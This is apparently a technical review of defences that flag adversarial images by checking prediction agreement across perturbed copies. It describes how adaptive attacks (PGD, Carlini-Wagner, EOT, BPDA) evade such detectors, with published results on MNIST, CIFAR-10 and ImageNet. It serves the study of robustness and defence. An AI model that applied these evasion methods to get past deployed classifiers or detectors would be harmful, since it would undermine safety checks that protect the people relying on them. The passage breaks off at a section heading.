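# Adaptive attacks on defences that detect adversarial inputs by neighbourhood agreement

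## Adversarial inputs, detectors and attackers who know the defence

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The usual example is a photograph with a pattern added to its pixels that is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences. One family of them makes many slightly changed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and checks whether the answers agree. If they disagree, the defence flags the input as suspicious or corrects the model's answer.

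These defences rely on the fact that many adversarial inputs lie just inside the region where the model answers wrongly. This makes the defences vulnerable to an attacker who knows how far from the input they check, because the attacker can search for an input around which the model's answers stay wrong out to that distance.

Most of the research is on image classifiers, and three datasets appear repeatedly: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

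### What counts as an adversarial input

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). A clean image is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, its true class is $y$, and the class the model assigns it is $C(x)$. An image $x'$ within a distance ε of $x$ is an untargeted adversarial input if $C(x') \neq y$, and a targeted one if $C(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong class the attacker picked in advance. Targeted attacks are harder because the model must output one particular wrong class. The distance between $x$ and $x'$ is the distortion, and the maximum distortion allowed, ε, is the perturbation budget.

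Three measures of distortion matter here:

- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single number, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$.
- RMS, the root mean square, is the L2 distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

The L∞, L2 and RMS sizes of a change to the same image can differ a great deal. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255, a common budget, gives an L∞ and RMS of about 0.031 and an L2 of about 1.74. If only one number changes, by 0.5, L∞ and L2 are both 0.5 while RMS is only 0.009. Some papers report RMS values as L2, so anyone comparing figures has to check which measure each paper used.

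The distortions can be tiny, and their direction matters far more than their size. Szegedy and colleagues fooled one ImageNet classifier with an average RMS distortion of 0.0065. On MNIST, an RMS distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while accuracy was still about 50% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

### Logits, boundaries and margins

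A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose a three-class model gives a photograph of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities are roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%, so the model classifies the photograph as a cat. The logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, is 2.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which their scores are equal, written $f_k(x) - f_\ell(x) = 0$ in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). Suppose a model gives an image a cat logit of 5 and a dog logit of 3. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to close this gap of 2. A change that lowers the cat logit by 1.1 and raises the dog logit by 1.1 leaves them at 3.9 and 4.1, so the model answers "dog" with a margin of 0.2.

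The distance to the decision boundary depends on how quickly the margin shrinks as the input moves, as well as on the margin itself. Suppose the cat–dog gap is 2. If one unit of L2 movement in the best direction shrinks the gap by 4, the boundary is about half a unit away; if it shrinks the gap by 0.5, the boundary is about four units away. In some models trained to resist attack, inputs with smaller margins do tend to be closer to the boundary. For such models, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports that even the 99th percentile of adversarial inputs' logit margins was far below the threshold it used to pick out fragile inputs. Small margins are to be expected here, because those adversarial inputs came from a search for the nearest point across the boundary.

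### Two standard attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) maximises the model's error within a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the standard attack for anyone who can compute gradients. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget, nudges every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats:

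$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\right)$$

PGD has no rule that stops it when the model's prediction changes. The loss keeps rising as the wrong class's lead grows, so PGD tends to continue past the decision boundary for as long as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that an attacker would gain little from searching for a better starting point.

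The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $t$ is the target. The first term charges for distortion. The second measures how far the target trails its best rival. With κ = 0, the setting they used by default, the second term reaches zero as soon as the target draws level. Going further then earns nothing and still costs distortion, so the search comes to rest just past the boundary. A binary search finds the smallest weight $c$ that still succeeds. Raising κ changes where the attack stops: with κ = 5, the cat photograph is not finished until "dog" leads "cat" by five logits.

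### Why a defence would look at the neighbours

An adversarial input just past a decision boundary should be easy to move back across it with a small change. Cao (2017) tested this on a handwritten 0 in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced one adversarial version for each of the nine wrong digits, and the paper sampled 10,000 points from a small hypercube around each version. The classifier labelled most of these points 0. If the boundary there were flat, an input on it would have about half its neighbours on each side, so the clear majority for 0 suggests that the region of wrong answers is a narrow pocket.

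*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that sampled perturbations, by contrast, rarely change the decision on clean inputs. The same paper infers from the existence of adversarial inputs that clean images also lie near the boundary. Both can be true because images have many dimensions. A random step in $n$ dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any given direction, or about one fifty-fifth for a CIFAR-10 image. So a clean image can be close to the boundary in one direction and still keep its label under random noise, which moves it very little in that direction.

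Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, put the same idea in terms of logits. Adding noise to a clean input leaves the true class's lead over the others roughly unchanged, but adding noise to an adversarial input partly undoes the attack, so the scores drift back towards the true class. They offered the claim about adversarial inputs as a conjecture about common attacks, whose perturbations seem to be fitted too closely to one exact input, though the definition of an adversarial input doesn't require it to be fragile in this way.

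A defence can use this fragility either to flag an input or to correct the answer. If the model classifies an input as "dog", but classifies 300 of its 1,000 neighbours as "dog" and 700 as "cat", the agreement rate is 30%. A detector would flag this input and leave someone else to decide what to do about it, though it will sometimes flag clean inputs too. A corrector would answer "cat", as Cao's majority vote would. Roth and colleagues built both versions from one set of statistics. An attacker can beat a majority vote by making the wrong class the most common answer among the neighbours, but a detector that demands 95% agreement requires the wrong class to be the answer for nearly all of them.

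### What the attacker knows

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals (causing any wrong answer or a chosen one), capabilities (usually a perturbation budget under a stated measure) and knowledge. Three cases of attacker knowledge come up repeatedly.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. For a neighbourhood check, that includes the neighbourhood size, the number of samples and the threshold, but not the random draws the defence will make when it tests an input. A query-only attacker can submit inputs and see the answers, sometimes with scores, but cannot inspect the model or the defence. An unaware attacker attacks the model alone, without knowing that a defence exists.

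In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that defenders should assume the white-box case. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise meets both conditions, but a fixed neighbourhood size probably does not, since someone with query access could estimate it by submitting inputs at various depths past the boundary and seeing which ones the detector accepts.

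An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Neighbourhood checks present the attacker with two practical problems. The checks are random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next, and many contain steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding or counting votes.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented it for physical objects, because adversarial images often stopped working when a camera saw them from a new angle. Their attack optimises the average result over many random transformations $t$, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

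$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested expectation over transformation (EOT) on 1,000 ImageNet images, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time. A wider set of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. To attack a neighbourhood check, the attacker uses the defence's own random changes as the transformations, so EOT searches directly for an input whose neighbours are also misclassified.

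Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with the missing gradients. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight levels, the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow. BPDA applies the real rounding when it computes the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step changed nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the technique and examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent strength to unusable gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had called an attack over all the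 random patterns computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

### The ten detectors of 2017

Much of the insistence on informed attackers goes back to one study. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detectors from seven recent papers and tried them against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than advertised even when the attacker was unaware of them, simply because the original tests had used weak attacks. Against a white-box attacker none held. Four of the ten show the range:

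| Detector | Images | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware | Mean L2 distortion, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% flagged | 100% of attacks succeed | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network reading the first one's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% flagged, at a 28% false alarm rate | Defeated | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 75% flagged | 98% of attacks succeed | 2.05 → 3.68 |
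| Blurring the image before classifying it | MNIST | 80% of attacks undone | Defeated | No increase |

The first row is the clearest warning against trusting a high detection rate. The detector had a detection rate of 98.5%, but an attacker who knew about it evaded it every time with 10% more distortion.

The dropout detector is the one most similar to a neighbourhood check. It runs the same image through the network 30 times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. It perturbs the model, while a neighbourhood check perturbs the input, but both assume that predictions for clean images will stay steady. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector caught 95% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it.

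Carlini and Wagner first added the detector's uncertainty score to their attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. This attempt failed because the score was on a scale that the search could not balance against distortion. They then removed the score, sampled a set of networks thinned by dropout, and searched for one image that fooled them all by summing the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss for each network. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the 60% detection rate would have been recorded as evidence of robustness.

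On CIFAR-10, the detector forced the attacker to increase the distortion about fivefold, to an L2 of 1.1, which is still invisible to the eye. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" describes this detector as the only one of the ten it tested that was not completely broken.

Two years later Carlini and colleagues called resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum" that implies nothing about later attacks. By 2020 designers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all tested this way, and circumvented every one with known techniques. One was the noise test of Roth and colleagues, who had reported that even an attacker who knew about it could not evade it.

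## How agreement across a neighbourhood is measured

A neighbourhood check runs the model on changed copies of an input and reduces the outputs to one score, which the defence compares with a threshold. Checks differ in how they change the input, how many copies they make and what they compute from the outputs. Two checks that differ only in what they compute can disagree about the same input.

### Drawing the neighbours

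The neighbourhood in Cao's majority vote is a hypercube containing every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most $r$ and stay between 0 and 1. The defence samples points uniformly at random from this hypercube. In the experiment with the handwritten 0, $r$ was 0.3, and the classifier assigned the label 0 to almost all of the 10,000 points around the clean image.

Other checks add Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ sets the neighbourhood size. If the number of pixel values $n$ is large, the noise moves nearly every copy of the image about the same L2 distance, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1. A check with a single noise level therefore samples a thin shell around the input and hardly any of the space inside it.

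A check can also use a fixed list of transformations. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) make six copies of each image. They rotate one by two degrees, brighten one by 10%, raise the contrast of one by 10%, add faint noise to one (σ = 0.01), blur one slightly and recompress one as a JPEG.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, give a formal definition of the agreement rate. If the model's answer on the input $x$ is class $t$, the agreement rate is the probability that it gives the same answer after random noise:

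$$p_\sigma(x) = P_{\epsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)}\left[\arg\max_i f_i(x+\epsilon) = t\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $t$ is the class the model predicted for the input, whether or not that prediction is correct. A defence can therefore estimate the rate without knowing the true label. It draws $M$ noisy copies of the input and computes the fraction that the model still assigns to $t$.

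### Neighbours found among training examples

In some detectors, the neighbours are examples retrieved from a stored dataset. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) leaves the input unchanged and, at each layer of the network, finds the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's. According to *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019), the method then counts the neighbours outside the majority class and compares this count with the counts for a held-out set of clean images. An unusually high count means that the training data give the prediction little support. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues link the retrieved neighbours into a graph, which a second network classifies as clean or adversarial.

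Altered copies of an input can lie much closer to it than retrieved examples do. Roth and colleagues found that PGD's adversarial images, at a budget of 8/255, were on average only 7.5% as far from their clean originals as from the nearest other image in the training or test set. A neighbourhood can therefore be large enough to include the clean original and still contain no other real image. The neighbours discussed here are altered copies.

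### Turning the outputs into a score

Take an invented model with two classes, "dog" and "cat", and an input that it classifies as "dog". The dog logit leads the cat logit by 8. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer, is 99.97%. A check draws ten neighbours:

| | Dog logit minus cat logit | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | dog | 99.97% |
| Two neighbours | 6 | dog | 99.8% |
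| Three neighbours | 5 | dog | 99.3% |
| Three neighbours | 4 | dog | 98.2% |
| One neighbour | 3 | dog | 95.3% |
| One neighbour | −4 | cat | 98.2% |

The agreement rate is 90%. A detector that demands 95% would flag the input, and one that demands 80% would accept it.

The average change in confidence is only 1.4 percentage points, even though one neighbour is now classified as a cat. This score compares the highest probability before and after the change, whichever class it belongs to. The neighbour classified as a cat has the same confidence as the three dogs with a lead of 4, so it adds no more to the score than each of them does. Kalita and Singh point out that their own version of the score has this weakness, since a model can switch classes at constant confidence and appear perfectly steady.

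The average shift in logits gives the most alarming result. The dog's lead falls from 8 to an average of 3.8, a loss of 4.2. The agreement rate reflects the one neighbour that crossed the boundary, but not the smaller leads in the other nine. Confidence also reflects little of that loss, because probabilities flatten out near 100%. Halving the lead from 8 to 4 lowers the model's confidence by less than two percentage points.

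To judge whether a shift of 4.2 is unusual, the defender needs to know how far clean images shift. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract the average shift for the same pair of classes on clean data and divide by the standard deviation of those clean shifts. If clean dog images shifted by 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the invented input would be three standard deviations above the average.

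A score can also compare all the probabilities instead of only the highest. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) sum the absolute changes that noise causes in the class probabilities. The maximum is 2, and the neighbour that became a cat scores 1.96, so this score detects the switch that the confidence score missed. The average over all ten neighbours is 0.22. Like the confidence score, it barely changes while the top probability stays near 100%. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, a 2018 paper on detecting classifier errors, found that stability scores computed from probabilities were consistently worse than those computed from logits. Turning logits into probabilities discards information, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

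Kalita and Singh's main measure, the consistency score, averages the agreement rate with one minus the change in confidence. The invented input scores (0.90 + 0.986)/2, or about 0.94. Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged between 0.91 and 0.94 on the four convolutional networks that Kalita and Singh adapted to that dataset, so this score would not stand out.

### What the sampling costs

A check with $K$ neighbours runs the model $K + 1$ times per input. The sampling error of the estimated agreement rate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the true rate is 95%, an estimate from 100 neighbours has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and cutting that to 0.2 points takes about 10,000 neighbours.

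Han and colleagues found that estimates for small image networks needed roughly 10,000 samples to settle. With that many samples, 50 CIFAR-10 images took 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU. They also derived a shortcut that treats the model as linear near the input and computes the agreement rate from the logits and their gradients, which took two seconds for the same 50 images. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the neighbourhood grows and the model's curvature starts to matter. They designed it for debugging models, where nobody is choosing inputs to exploit the approximation.

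Defences usually use fewer samples. Roth and colleagues draw 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise. They report that using only the best combination of type and strength, with fewer samples, is about ten times faster and performs almost as well. Kalita and Singh use only six copies, but their check still made classification 8 to 15 times slower, whereas reading off the confidence needs no extra pass.

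### When a neighbour can change the label

The extra passes are worth running only if they add information that the model's output on the original input does not provide. Kalita and Singh address this question with an inequality that links a change of label to the logit margin.

Let γ be the logit margin on the input, and let Δ be the logit displacement, the list of changes in each logit between the input and a neighbour. Suppose the model answers "dog" on the input and "cat" on the neighbour. On the input, the cat logit was at least γ behind. To catch up, it must have gained at least γ relative to the dog logit:

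$$\gamma \leq \Delta_{cat} - \Delta_{dog} \leq |\Delta_{cat}| + |\Delta_{dog}|$$

The size of the whole displacement is $\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$, so the squares of these two changes add up to at most $\|\Delta\|_2^2$. Two numbers under that constraint have the largest possible sum when they are equal, and that sum is $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$. Therefore

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

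The inequality holds for every classifier and every way of altering the input. If the margin is larger than √2 times the largest displacement among the neighbours, the neighbours all agree. The constant √2 cannot be any smaller. With a margin of 2, for example, lowering the dog logit by 1 and raising the cat logit by 1 produces an exact tie. The displacement is then √2, and √2 times that is 2, which equals the margin.

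The implication runs in one direction only. Adding 10 to every logit is a large displacement, but it changes no label.

Han and colleagues' formula for a linear model with two classes shows the same dependence on the margin:

$$p_\sigma(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma s}\right)$$

Here $s$ is how much the margin changes per unit of L2 movement in the steepest direction, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the earlier example, where the cat–dog gap is 2 and shrinks by 4 per unit, noise with σ = 0.25 gives an agreement rate of Φ(2), or 97.7%, and σ = 0.5 gives Φ(1), or 84.1%. If $s$ were the same for every input, agreement would rank inputs in the same order as the margin, and drawing neighbours would be unnecessary. Agreement can give a defender new information only if $s$ varies between inputs in a way related to whether the model is right.

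### When agreement adds nothing

Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition applies to any classifier. Agreement adds nothing to the clean output if, among inputs with the same clean logits, the displacements of correctly and incorrectly classified inputs follow the same distribution.

Under the condition, the best possible error detector built from the clean logits does not improve when agreement is added. The agreement rate and the change in confidence depend only on the clean logits and the displacements. The detector already has the logits, and the displacements are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

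The condition compares agreement with the best use of the logits, and plain confidence is only one use of them. Agreement could therefore in principle beat plain confidence even where the condition holds, so comparing the two requires an experiment.

The condition can also fail. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that its logits match those of a genuine, confidently classified photograph of a dog. Blurring both images might remove part of the attacker's pattern but leave the real dog almost unchanged. A detector could then distinguish the two images by their displacements, even though their clean outputs were the same.

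### Errors on clean images

Kalita and Singh compared consistency with confidence in 201 evaluations, each on 1,000 images. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer; chance gives 0.5. The main comparison used four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) that others had trained on ImageNet. They froze the networks' weights and trained a new output layer for each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, two other sets of natural images, and a set of retinal scans. They ran every combination of network and dataset with three random seeds.

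| Models | Confidence | Consistency score | Agreement rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CNNs | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures on CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

For the frozen CNNs, consistency scored 0.057 lower than confidence (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it scored lower in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The gap was smallest for the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, but even there consistency beat confidence in only 3 of 42 runs. Adding the agreement rate to a statistical model that already used confidence and the margin raised the model's AUROC by 0.001.

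They also tested the explanation directly. In each of 84 runs on the frozen networks, they sorted the images into ten groups by logit margin, then checked whether displacement size distinguished errors from correct answers within a group. The AUROC was 0.515. The test only approximates the redundancy condition, because the groups held the margin fixed and not the full set of logits, but the result matches what the condition would predict. Correct and incorrect images moved by similar amounts, and those that changed label mostly had small margins.

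With six neighbours, the agreement rate has only seven possible values. The frozen CNNs changed their answer on about 5.4% of the altered copies, so at least two thirds of the images had perfect agreement and tied for the highest rate. These ties must account for some of the agreement rate's weakness, and a check with 1,000 neighbours would have fewer of them. They would not explain the whole result, because the displacement is continuous and barely separated the errors either. Stronger transformations didn't help. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, raising the strength of all six to the highest of five levels lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

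One perturbation-based method did beat plain confidence, scoring 0.939 against 0.920 on the fully trained networks. It averages the model's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the input to get a better estimate of that confidence, and does not measure whether the copies disagree.

Han and colleagues concluded that confidence is a poor stand-in for agreement. They trained a small network to tell images with high agreement from images with low agreement, and it was right 92% of the time. The same network trained to tell high confidence from low was right only 58% of the time. Kalita and Singh also found only a moderate rank correlation between the margin and the agreement rate, averaging 0.55. These results are compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, because the extra information in agreement has little to do with whether the answer is correct on clean images.

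In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) proposed that a model's predictions are unstable both on adversarial inputs and on images it gets wrong without an attack. They scored each image by comparing the model's probabilities on the image and on its mirror image. In their tests, the score separated ordinary mistakes from correct answers less well than it separated adversarial inputs, and they trained a separate detector for the ordinary mistakes.

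Improving a score based on training neighbours can help little once the score is combined with the model's confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measured the benefit of comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class. This raised the AUROC for error detection by 5.6 percentage points when the distance score was used alone, but by about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence. However, after removing the directions that vary most across the training data, Shin and Kim found a part of the representation that still added information.

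### Attacks unaware of the check

The redundancy condition should fail for adversarial inputs, and Kalita and Singh predicted before running the experiment that consistency would detect them better than confidence. They attacked the fourteen networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, using 500 images per run and three seeds. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a random start, at L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and it was not designed to evade the consistency check. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

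| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency score, six transformations | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Agreement rate alone | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Shift in the last hidden layer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Against an attacker unaware of the defence, consistency beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. When Kalita and Singh's attacker also optimised for stability, the consistency score could fall below chance too, although far fewer attacks then changed the answer.

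Confidence does worse than chance because a detector based on it flags low-confidence inputs, and PGD produces high-confidence ones. PGD keeps going past the decision boundary, so it moves probability away from the true class and, in practice, into one wrong class. A larger budget lets it move further. At 8/255, an AUROC of 0.02 means that the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs of one clean and one attacked image. Papernot and McDaniel had already noted that networks are often more confident on adversarial inputs than on legitimate ones.

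A defender could reverse the rule and flag high-confidence inputs, which would score about 0.98 against this attack. But the reversed rule would also flag the clean images on which the model is most confident. It would miss the default Carlini-Wagner attack because that attack stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

The excess confidence probably makes scores that measure changes in probability look more effective than they are. Yu and colleagues observe that when an attack pushes the wrong class's probability close to its maximum, noise changes the probability more, which makes the input easier to detect. When they attacked their own noise check, they aimed for the original image's probabilities with the true and target classes swapped, so that the model would be no more confident on the adversarial input than on the clean one.

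The best score in the table measures how far the transformations move the activations in the network's last hidden layer, which it uses to compute the logits. Like the average shift in logits, this score detects movement even when the label doesn't change.

The row for noise alone is the most relevant to checks that sample random neighbours. There, consistency distinguished attacked images from clean ones slightly better than chance at 2/255 but far worse than chance at the larger budgets, where predictions were usually steadier on the attacked images. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, while a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.031. PGD had moved the images far enough past the boundary that the noise rarely changed the wrong answer, even though the attack was not designed to evade the check.

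## How the size of the neighbourhood is chosen

If the noise is too weak to move attacked images back across the decision boundary, a defender can strengthen it, but stronger noise also moves more clean images across a boundary. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on medical scans, states that the noise must be strong enough to cancel the attack but weak enough to leave predictions on clean images roughly unchanged. It also notes that raising the noise level and the detection threshold together increases both detections and false alarms.

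### Enlarging the neighbourhood until clean accuracy falls

Cao's majority vote, which the paper calls region-based classification, takes its neighbourhood size from clean images alone. If the hypercube around an adversarial input is too small, it does not reach the region of the true class and the vote stays wrong. If the hypercube around a clean input is too large, it takes in the regions of other classes. A defender usually has no access to the images an attacker will use, so Cao tunes the radius on 5,000 clean images held back from training:

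1. Measure the plain classifier's accuracy on these images.
2. Start with a radius $r$ of 0 and increase it in steps of 0.01.
3. At each step, measure the accuracy of the majority vote.
4. When the vote becomes less accurate than the plain classifier, stop and go back one step.

Each vote uses 1,000 sampled neighbours, so testing each radius takes about five million runs of the model. Cao keeps the largest radius that passes because it should force an attacker to move the input furthest past the boundary.

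The search gave a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. On test images, the vote had the same accuracy as the plain classifier, 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.1%.

Cao then attacked 100 test images from each dataset, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes. The attacks below targeted the plain classifier without accounting for the vote. Three are versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimise different measures of distortion, including L0, the number of changed pixels. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel's value by the same amount in one step, and its iterative version takes many small steps. The saliency map attack changes one or two pixels at a time by a fixed amount.

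| Targeted attack | MNIST success, plain → vote | CIFAR-10 success, plain → vote |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% → 0.2% | 100% → 2.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 100% → 19.1% | 100% → 6.3% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% → 0.1% | 100% → 29% |
| Fast gradient sign | 38% → 11% | 72% → 50% |
| Saliency map | 100% → 53% | 100% → 78% |

The cruder attacks succeeded against the vote more often. On MNIST, the saliency map attack changed 72 pixels per image on average, while the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner changed only 19. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method used an L∞ distortion of 0.024, against 0.007 for Carlini-Wagner. Cao speculates that an attack that changes an image more than necessary tends to land further past the boundary, where the hypercube contains less of the true class's region.

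The iterative attack fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10 its distortion was almost as small as Carlini-Wagner's (0.008 against 0.007), yet it survived the vote ten times as often. It moves in fixed steps of 1/256, or about 0.004, so it covered the whole distance in two steps and could easily overshoot on the second. On MNIST, where its distortion was 0.183, one step was only 2% of the distance, and the attack rarely survived the vote.

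An attacker who would accept any wrong answer succeeded much more often. On CIFAR-10, the vote still gave a wrong answer for 16% of images under the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, 85% under the iterative attack and 100% under the fast gradient sign method.

The radius search does not account for the attacker's perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.02 is smaller than the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, so an attacker who uses the whole budget can leave the clean image outside the hypercube. The stopping rule is also sensitive, because one extra error among the 5,000 images can end the search, and the CIFAR-10 radius is only two steps from zero.

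A detector also cannot simply adopt Cao's radius. If 60% of a clean image's neighbours are classified correctly, the majority vote is correct, but a detector that requires 95% agreement would flag the image.

### The arithmetic of a flat boundary

A simple model shows how the neighbourhood size affects both the attacker and the false alarm rate. Suppose the decision boundary near an adversarial input is perfectly flat and the input lies at an L2 depth $m$ past it. Han and colleagues' formula for a linear model then applies, with the depth $m$ in place of the margin divided by its slope, $\gamma/s$. The number of pixels does not matter, because only movement perpendicular to the boundary can change the answer. The agreement rate is

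$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

| Depth past the boundary | 0 | 0.5σ | σ | 1.645σ | 2.326σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 50% | 69% | 84% | 95% | 99% |

An attacker has to move the input 1.645σ past the boundary to pass a check that requires 95% agreement. For noise with σ = 0.01, that distance is 0.016, about 1% of the maximum L2 distance of 1.74 allowed by an L∞ limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

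The same formula applies to clean inputs. A clean image at distance $d$ from the boundary has an agreement rate of Φ(d/σ), so the check flags it if $d$ is less than 1.645σ. An attacker who starts from that image must cover the distance $d$ to the boundary and then another 1.645σ. Take an invented set of clean images whose distances from the boundary range evenly from 0 to 1:

| σ | Clean images flagged | Distortion needed from an image at distance 0.5 |
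|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 33% | 0.83 |

A larger σ causes more false alarms and increases the distortion an attacker needs. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the false alarms but increases the required distortion by only 25%.

The model also shows how large σ must be to block every attack within a given distortion budget. Every clean image that the check accepts is at least 1.645σ from the boundary, so an attack on it needs a distortion of at least 3.29σ. For that to exceed an L2 budget of 0.5, σ must be above 0.152, and the check then flags every clean image within 0.25 of the boundary. On Cao's plain CIFAR-10 classifier, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average distortion of 0.11, so more than half of the images must be within 0.25 of the boundary and would be flagged. Certified radii come from a similar calculation that does not assume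 a flat boundary.

### What noise reveals about distance

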